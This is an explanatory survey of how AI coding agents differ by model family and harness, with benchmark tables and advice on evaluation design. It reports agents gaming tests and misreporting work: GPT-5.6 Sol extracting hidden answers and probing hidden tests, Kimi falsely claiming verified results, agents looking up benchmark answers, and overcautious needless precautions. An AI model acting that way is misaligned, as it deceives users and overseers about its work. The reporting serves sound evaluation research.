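| Model | Goal reached, with skill | Conventions followed, without skill | Conventions followed, with skill | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
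| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 | 51.9 | 81.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.6 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 84.3 | 36.3 | 57.3 | 33% |

Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 are 5.5 points apart on reaching the goal and 28 points apart on following the conventions. Kimi, MiniMax 2.7 and Qwen3-Coder-Next trail the strongest models by 20 to 30 points on conventions. An evaluator who checked only whether the task was done would see much less difference between these models.

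Part of the reason is that these goals were easy. Most agents scored around 90% on them without the skill, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not produce tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Goals were much harder to meet in the longer projects that Wen and colleagues used, where even Opus 4.6 delivered every required function in only 37% of projects.

When a model ignores a convention, what the user loses depends on why the convention was there. One task is to repair a script that uploads files to Hugging Face, and the skill requires the script to read its password-like access token from the computer's settings. A script with the token written into a command also works, but the token can then end up in a log or a shared file. The skill also requires the current command-line program instead of the outdated one. In other projects, the team might end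 up with a library that nobody knows how to maintain, or a file that colleagues can't find because its name breaks the pattern.

A passing test suite shows that the program works, but not which of the 20 conventions the agent ignored. The user also has to check all of them, which can use up much of the time the agent saved.

Claude models lead this test and trail on IFBench. Model age can't explain the reversal, because Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were scored on both tests. In the skills study, Claude models ran in Anthropic's own harness and the Claude judge may have favoured them, but Opus 4.7 also came first in the study by Huang and colleagues, which used a GPT judge. The more likely explanation is that the tests use different kinds of instructions. IFBench's instructions are about arbitrary features of a text, such as which letter a word starts with, while project rules and skills usually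 have a purpose that fits the work.

Other families' results also vary by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 points higher than Kimi K2.6 at following skills but 2 points lower on the long projects. None of the three studies of coding agents includes a Grok model, so Grok's lead on IFBench is weak evidence of how well it would follow a project's rules.

### The letter and the intent

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to change "price" to "cost" throughout the billing program. Following this literally would rename a field that the shop's payment provider expects, which would stop payments. An agent that infers the owner's intent would leave the field alone, but it might also skip the label that customers see, which may be what the owner wanted changed.

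Reading instructions literally works best for the user when something else depends on the exact wording, such as a program that will read the output or a contract that fixes its terms. It is also safer for limits. If a user bans edits to the test file and the agent decides the user can't have meant it, the ban no longer protects the file. Inferring intent works better for goals, because users make mistakes when stating them and leave out what seems obvious. A wrong guess about a goal does less harm if the agent states the guess and the user can easily undo the change.

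There is little evidence that families differ here, partly because most of these benchmarks score only literal compliance. The skills study offers an indirect measure, since agents without the skill had to guess its conventions. Opus 4.8 followed 59.8% of them, GPT-5.4 56.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 55.1%, a small spread among strong models. However, many of the conventions are arbitrary, so understanding the user better would not help a model guess them.

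HiL-Bench, another Scale Labs test, measures whether agents notice that information is missing and ask a suitable question. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 (66.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (65.3%). No Claude or Gemini model was in the top three. GPT-6 Astra's score fits thezvi's complaint that the later GPT-6.2 Astra often misses what the user wanted, although an agent that is poor at asking questions can still be good at guessing what the user wants.

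A direct test would need pairs of tasks with the same odd instruction. In one task of each pair, the context would show that the user made a mistake, and in the other that the user meant it. An agent that always follows the instruction literally would fail half the tasks, and so would one that always corrects the user.

### When the instructions conflict

When instructions from different sources conflict, an agent should follow the one with higher priority. Huang and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with nine older models, placing contradictory rules in different parts of what the agent reads. System prompts (the developer's standing instructions), project files and user messages tied for the highest average rank, followed by tool descriptions and then skills. System prompts are meant to outrank user messages but had no overall advantage over them. The experiment used only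 four pairs of conflicting rules, and three of the nine models didn't show the full pattern, so other conflicts could turn out differently. Still, the results give developers some reason not to put an essential rule only in a skill.

Instruction priority doesn't resolve a conflict between two demands from the same user. Suppose the user wants a price of 2.675 to round to 2.68, but a test that the agent must not edit requires 2.67. The agent could stop, or it could ask which figure is right. Asking is best if the user is available and little work can continue without the answer. If the user is away, it is more useful to fix the rounding, leave the test failing and explain why. The agent could also silently change the task, for example by adding a special case that satisfies the test. The test would then pass, and the user would have no reason to look for the wrong price. In AgentHabit, GPT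 and Claude models were more open about such conflicts than Qwen and Google models.

The developer's wording can affect whether an agent refers a problem to a person or simply stops. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs, each with a real bug and a protected test that no correct repair could pass. The agents could take the same actions under two sets of standing instructions, but one set told them to stop if they found a flawed test, while the other didn't specify how to end. Fable referred the problem to a person in every run without the stop instruction, but usually stopped without referring it when given that instruction. Gemini also referred the problem less often when told to stop, while Sol seldom referred it under either set.

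The study had only two to seven runs for each combination of model and condition. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the sentence about stopping may not be the only cause. But Fable's behavior changed as it would if the model took that sentence literally. A developer who wants to hear about impossible requirements should ask the agent to stop and report which ones conflict.

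## How much of a difference comes from the model and how much from its setup?

The split between model and setup depends on which models, harnesses and tasks a study includes. Nobody can observe an agent's model by itself, because it always runs in a harness, with a prompt and an effort setting that can each change its behavior. For example, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 5 delegates to subagents more readily than earlier models. But it never delegated in OverclaimBench's main experiment, probably because of a reported instruction in Claude Code not to. An evaluator who saw only those runs could easily attribute the lack of delegation to the model instead of the harness.

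### One common harness or each developer's own

Researchers usually compare models in one of two ways. They run every model in the same harness, as Lu and colleagues did in AcademiClaw, or they run each model in its developer's own harness, as Smyth and colleagues did with the closed models in OverclaimBench. To see what each design can show, it helps to think of a score as a sum of parts:

score = M + H + P + chance

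M is the model's average score across harnesses. H is how much a harness raises or lowers the average model's score. P is the effect of the pairing, which is how far this model's score in this harness is above or below M + H.

In a common harness, H is the same for models A and B, so it cancels out:

score of A − score of B = (M of A − M of B) + (P of A − P of B) + chance

When models share a harness, the pairing effects don't cancel, so the harness can favour one model even if nobody intended it to. When each model runs in its own harness, the harness's own effect (H) doesn't cancel either. That comparison tells buyers what they need to know, which is which product works better, but it doesn't show whether the model or the harness is responsible. Researchers have to run several models in several harnesses to separate the effects of the model, the harness and their pairing.

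### Five models in four harnesses

Li and colleagues did this with five models, four harnesses and three benchmarks, for 60 combinations. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on each benchmark, bringing the total to 66 configurations and 6,204 trajectories. The harnesses differ a great deal; for example, PI gives the model four tools, while DeepSeek Harness gives it 26. The table shows the percentage of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each configuration solved.

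| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

GPT leads Claude by an average of 13.1 points across the four harnesses they share, but Claude leads by 7.94 points in OpenHands and trails by 30.16 in PI. Relative to that average, the pairing of model and harness shifts the comparison by about 21 points in Claude's favour in OpenHands and 17 points in GPT's favour in PI.

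Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, and each task had one counted run, so the lead could be due to chance. The 38-point change in the gap between OpenHands and PI equals 24 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part. The next table shows the results from the 20 published scores for the four shared harnesses on each benchmark. The last column combines the effect of the pairing with chance because there were no repeated runs to separate them.

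| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The harness seems almost irrelevant on Terminal-Bench 4, even though Claude and GPT swapped ranks there when the harness changed. One reason is that Kimi and DeepSeek solved few tasks in any harness, which makes the differences between models very large. With only Claude, GPT and GLM included, the model's share of the variation in scores falls to 48%, and the share from model-harness pairing and chance rises to 41%. The other reason is that a harness has little average effect if it helps one model and hurts another.

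The best harness for a model also tends to change with the task. Of the five models, only Kimi had the same best harness on all three benchmarks. It scored highest in openJiuwen, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. But openJiuwen had an advantage on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, because Li and colleagues set it, but not the other harnesses, to show the model at each turn how much time was left. That can't explain why Kimi also scored highest in openJiuwen on ALE-CLI, where the harness didn't show the time left.

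### Are developers' own harnesses better?

Models do not always score best in their own developer's harness. Claude Code gave Claude its best score on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI and its second-best on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex gave GPT its fourth-best score of five on TUA-Bench, its third-best on ALE-CLI and its second-best on Terminal-Bench 4. DeepSeek Harness gave DeepSeek's model its best score on Terminal-Bench 4, by one task, and its worst on the other two benchmarks.

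Training may account for some of the fit between a model and a harness. Li and colleagues cite *Polar* (2026), which trained the same model further in different harnesses. Its score rose by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the model's own harness. The model may have had less to gain there because it had already learned to work in that harness.

Cost varies across harnesses as much as the scores do. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. Claude cost $20.28 per task in PI, where it scored lowest, and about $12.90 in OpenHands, where it scored highest. Codex was the cheapest harness for GPT on this benchmark and Claude Code was the cheapest for Claude, but on ALE-CLI Claude Code was the most expensive harness for Claude. Comparing the costs of two models in one harness may therefore lead someone to choose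 the wrong model for another.

### What happens after an error

Li and colleagues compared ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4 to find out why a model does better in one harness than another. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. The researchers labelled all 192 signals that something had gone wrong and the agent's response to each.

In 180 cases, the model responded on its own initiative. It tried to diagnose or patch the problem in 133 of the 192 cases and succeeded in 116 of those. The models could therefore usually repair an error once they knew about it, and the harness affected whether they found out and had a chance to respond. Three differences between the harnesses mattered in particular:

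- **Time limits:** PI puts no time limit on commands by default. On Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, 34 PI runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, which may help explain why it does well there.
- **Repeated errors:** OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had kept calling the editing tool without the content that the tool requires. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.
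- **Interrupted turns:** PI ends the run if the model reaches its output limit in the middle of a turn, while openJiuwen asks it to continue. Of 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed, 48 went on to score above zero.

One TUA-Bench task shows how a harness's time limit on commands can affect the result. Kimi had to move some text in an image, and it wrote a script for the image editor GIMP that didn't close the program. In the PI harness, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the run scored 0. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the mistake, saw that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. This was partly luck, since the command could have hung before saving anything.

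Not all of these differences come from the design of the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, connection errors with the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs, and Li and colleagues scored those turns as failures. Kimi's 11.1% in PI may therefore understate what it can do there.

### Checks that the agent made itself

None of the harnesses gives the agent the benchmark's hidden tests, so the agent has to devise its own. This is why Kimi could wrongly claim in 35 reports that it had verified every requirement.

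In one of these tasks, Kimi had to design a chip for a simple game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Working in openJiuwen, it made repairs that removed more than 99% of the mismatch. It then brought the measured mismatch to zero by comparing frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own simulation. When openJiuwen prompted it to recheck every requirement, it used the same faulty comparison for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed every test.

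openJiuwen sent that recheck request on 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that the researchers read. This is consistent with Wiedmann and colleagues' finding that telling agents to verify their work has little effect on their scores.

### A study in which the harness hardly mattered

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used a framework called Corral to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight scientific fields, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study included more than 25,000 runs, and each model was tested in two harnesses. The harness accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, while the language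 model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%.

The choice of tools also depended more on the model than on the harness. The mix of tool calls was similar in both harnesses but differed between models in some fields. For example, only GPT-4o used code to work out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit, while Claude used code the most in molecular simulations. Claude tended to make more tool calls overall. Two experts labelled behaviours such as planning and unnecessary tool use in 773 runs, and most of these behaviours varied more between models than between harnesses.

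The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about harnesses in general, because the two in this study were nearly identical, much more alike than PI and OpenHands are. Both have the same tools and limits and store the conversation in the same way. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, while in the other it makes the calls in a structured format.

The models, in contrast, differed widely. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-OSS produced malformed output in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude. A harness that helped GPT-OSS correct its output might have narrowed that gap, but the researchers deliberately left out such help. The 41.4% figure also doesn't reflect a single score for each model, because Ríos-García and colleagues measured reasoning ability separately in each field, so a model could rank high in one and low in another.

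The researchers also found that in 68% of the runs they analysed, agents failed to use evidence they had gathered. In one case, Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, then guessed other molecules without consulting the list. This part of the study used runs from only one of the two harnesses, so it can't support the researchers' conclusion that such failures persist across harnesses.

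### Do habits follow the model while scores depend on the pairing?

Both studies can be right if a model keeps many of its habits when it changes harness, but those habits affect its score differently. GPT-6 Astra's habit of setting time limits on commands is a plausible example. The limits prevent a command from running forever in PI, but would make less difference in a harness that already limits every command.

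This explanation is only partly right, because the harness can change a model's habits too. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, PI called GPT-6 Astra 2,560 times, while DeepSeek Harness called it 11,879 times. Kimi's repeated editing error disappeared when Kimi had different tools. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* likewise found that the harness usually affected coding agents' behaviour more than the model did.

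The types of tools a model prefers may carry over between harnesses better than the number of calls it makes, but neither study tests this directly. Li and colleagues have published their trajectories, so other researchers could label each model's habits in all four harnesses and see which stay the same.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

The harness can substantially change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

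The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness too. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but never fell below 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, even with effort set to "none". The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from all developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A common harness and a developer's own harness differ in purpose in the same way.

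OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its claim that these settings matter.

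Comparisons between models are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%.

### What developers say about their models' habits

Developers publish guides on prompting their models, including how to correct unwanted habits. The table compares some tendencies described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's guide.

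| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Eagerness to use tools | May use subagents less than the developer wants | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse tools if the prompt pushes too hard; Opus 4.6 may use subagents when a simple search would do |
| Checking | Tests code thoroughly, and sometimes too broadly on small tasks | Opus 5 checks its work without an instruction to do so, and may check too much if it gets one |
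| Persistence | May stop to ask a question when the user expects it to make an assumption and continue | Some models may wrap up early as they near the limit of their context |
| Literal reading | Fills routine gaps from context, but unclear instructions in a skill may make it pause | May only suggest changes when the user says "can you suggest some changes" but wants them made |

Anthropic and OpenAI both address the ambiguity of requests that begin with "can you". Anthropic advises users to ask directly for the change they want. OpenAI offers developers a prompt meant to make the model act on such requests instead of just confirming that it can do the task or proposing a plan.

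The guides are statements by the developers, not measurements, and they mostly compare a model with its predecessors from the same company, so they can't show whether Astra tests more than Opus 5. But they are consistent with some independent results. Opus 5 took by far the most needless precautions in *ParanoiaEval*, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a close relative of Astra, often ran the full test suite when nobody set a limit.

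OpenAI also describes Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. In AgentHabit's tablet example, it might therefore ask which device the family had, which the older GPT model did not do.

The guides also show a problem with giving every model the same prompt. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to check their answer against stated criteria before finishing, but tells developers to remove such instructions for Opus 5. A shared harness that includes this instruction may improve one model's work but only slow another down. Writing a separate prompt for each model avoids this, but then the prompts differ as well as the models.

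How much a prompt matters depends on what it asks for and what the evaluator measures. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. The agents' habits may still have changed, since a test of finished code can miss extra checks or questions. Some prompts also change habits more than others. Most of Song and colleagues' instructions to adopt rare habits had little effect on Gemma models, while the stated limits in Luo, Liu and colleagues' study nearly eliminated extra checks by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

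## How should agent evaluations account for these differences?

An evaluator who runs each task once and reports only the share solved will miss most of the differences between model families. To measure them, evaluators need to run each task several times, include more kinds of tasks and read the trajectories.

### Repeat each task

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is pᵏ. The evaluator then averages pass^k over the tasks.

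An erratic agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task has the same average success rate as a steady agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds in all five attempts (pass^5) | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds in at least one of five | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.00 | 0.80 |

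Which agent is better depends on whether the user can recognise a failure. A programmer with a good test suite can rerun the erratic agent until the tests pass, and five attempts will nearly always be enough. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended would be better off with the steady agent, because the airline can learn which requests to send to its staff.

An evaluator who sees c successes in n runs of a task can estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10. The same measure applies to behaviors such as disclosing unfinished work. An agent that does this 80% of the time on every task has a 33% chance of doing it five times in a row.

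Repeating runs makes an evaluation more expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton-led project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, one pass through 100 tasks costs $184 and five passes cost $920. Repeats also can't replace a wider range of tasks. Running the steady agent five times shows that its results are consistent, but doesn't make its 80% average a better guide to other tasks.

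### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how agents behave when they repeat a task or face a slightly altered version of it. The Princeton study, which appeared at ICML, covers six models from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches and file handling, and completed 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers used twelve measures in four groups.

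| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost each time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Success despite new wording, changed data formats or failing tools | Five paraphrases per task, renamed fields and reformatted dates, and a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches results | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
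| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how harmful that was | GPT-4o judged the trajectories |

For outcome consistency, the researchers compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed. Using five runs per task makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0.

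Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over 24 months of releases. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* reported at the preprint stage that the three developers' models had similar overall reliability, although Anthropic's did better in some cases. The type of task can matter more than the developer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

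Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. An evaluator should therefore need fewer repeats to learn which tools an agent tends to use than to learn the order in which it uses them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and Claude models did best. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. Discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing would score about 0.5. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents got 79.2% of the questions right but had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57. Asking that agent how confident it was would give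 a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

The next table compares two GPT models on τ-bench, using scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
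| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.872 | 1.000 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency hardly changed. With only 26 tasks, however, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

Reliability needs to be measured separately because current models do fail, and two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as the erratic and steady agents do. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, which is true of a model that never fails.

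The study is also limited as a comparison of model families because it included no Grok or open-weight models and used one harness per benchmark. The researchers also turned off random word sampling in models that allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Vary the wording

Most agents in the study coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but several did worse when the researchers only rephrased the request. In one example, a formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a lowercase message ending in "latest census pls". The score is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1, and it ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA.

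Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy when τ-bench tasks were rephrased. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a τ-bench agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search. A test that words each task only one way may therefore rank two models by how well that wording suits them.

Evaluations should report the ratio alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku had a ratio of 1.000 on τ-bench but solved only 20.5% of the tasks, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The ratio is also capped at 1, so an unlucky loss on the paraphrases can lower it, but a lucky gain can't raise it above 1.

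Evaluators can test paraphrases with few extra runs by using a different wording for each repeat of a task. They also need to repeat the original wording a few times to measure how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. Checking that the paraphrases mean the same thing takes more work. For example, an agent should edit the code when told "fix the failing test" but not when asked "can you suggest a fix for the failing test".

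### Name the harness, the effort setting and the cost

Changing the harness can reverse a ranking, so evaluations should report each score with both the model and the harness. They should also state the reasoning effort. The next table shows Claude Opus 4.1's scores on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results. The figures without extra reasoning come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*, and the others come from its *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*.

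| Harness | No extra reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, built for this benchmark | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($510) |
| General-purpose harness | 35.6% ($375) | 33.3% ($358) |

The same model's score varies by almost 18 points here. High effort lowered the score in both harnesses, although the larger drop is only four tasks out of 45. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, high effort raised the score from 7.3% to 13.8% and doubled the cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons, so evaluators can't assume that the highest setting gives a model's best score.

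Cost can also change which model a buyer should choose. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Evaluations should include failed runs in the cost, since users pay for those too.

Running every model in every harness is the best way to separate the effects of the model from those of the harness, but using four harnesses takes four times as many runs as using one. A design with fewer runs tests all the models in one common harness, then tests each on a subset of tasks in its developer's own harness. If even that takes too many runs, the evaluator can at least report which harness each model used and avoid drawing conclusions about the model alone.

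The report should also give the exact model version, the date and the company that served the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the task sample, the mix of difficulty and the judge can also change a ranking.

### Keep the trajectories and read some of them

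Trajectories can show that a score is misleading. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task, and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that one τ-bench harness had given agents examples from the test itself, so they had to discard the results.

The Princeton team later audited its own GAIA harness and found faults that had distorted scores. Agents could open a folder that contained the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that published them, which made scores too high. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel file fail, which made scores too low.

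*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even well-built benchmarks need log analysis, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use, and a record of success or failure isn't enough for that. It also argues that reading a few trajectories closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. That is plausible when nobody has read any yet, but a small sample can miss a rare behaviour. If an agent fakes a test result in 5% of its runs, 20 randomly chosen trajectories have a 64% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 trajectories.

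The harness should store the trajectories where the agent can't change them. Publishing them lets other researchers check the results, but it can also leak the answers to future models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts the trajectories it publishes, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, because its *TAU-bench Airline* page explains how to decrypt them.

### One habit and three very different results

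In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions of its work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

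| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the highest were right, the model would be far beyond both, and beyond anything METR's tasks can measure reliably.

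None of the three scoring rules shows how capable the model is. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants the task's rules followed, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a hidden answer as equal to writing the program. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting figures robust.

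An evaluator in this position should publish the result under each rule, as METR did, and the rate of cheating, which METR's post does not give. This takes little extra work once someone has identified the cheating, which is the laborious part. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on the setup as well as the model.

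### Include tasks that need no tool and tasks that nobody can do

The test should include tasks that the model can do without tools, because tasks that need a tool can't show whether the model calls tools unnecessarily. The evaluator has to identify the tasks each model can do without tools, which means running every task several extra times per model with tools disabled.

Impossible tasks make it easier to judge how honestly an agent reports failure, because they produce more failures to examine. An agent that solves 95 of 100 tasks fails only five times, which is too few to judge from. Adding 20 impossible tasks and running each five times gives 100 more failures. The billing agent could be given a protected test that contradicts the user's instructions, or be asked to summarise a file that doesn't exist.

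Impossible tasks are hard to write, because an agent may find a legitimate solution that the evaluator missed. Evaluations also still need long but possible tasks, where an agent can hide unfinished work.

Evaluations should score abstentions separately and state the penalty for wrong answers. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 and a larger share of its answers were right, according to a researcher's post on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. But AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it gave no answer even after finding the right information.

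### Score the report as well as the work

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 tasks. Agent A succeeds on 70 and reports 24 of its 30 failures as successes. Agent B succeeds on 64 and reports 6 of its 36 failures as successes. The company gives 2 points for each success. It subtracts 1 point for a failure the agent discloses, because someone has to redo the work, and 10 points for a failure reported as a success, because the company acts on bad work before it notices the problem.

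| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 × 2 = 140 | 64 × 2 = 128 |
| Disclosed failures | 6 × −1 = −6 | 30 × −1 = −30 |
| Undisclosed failures | 24 × −10 = −240 | 6 × −10 = −60 |
| Total | −106 | 38 |

Agent A has a higher success rate than B, but the company would be better off using no agent than using A. If an undisclosed failure subtracts u points, A scores 134 − 24u and B scores 98 − 6u. A scores higher only if u is less than 2, meaning an undisclosed failure does less than twice the harm of a disclosed one.

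The evidence that B reports its failures more honestly is also stronger than the evidence that A is more capable. If the runs are independent, a 6-point gap on 100 tasks is smaller than its standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between misreporting 80% of failures and misreporting 17% is far too large to be due to chance.

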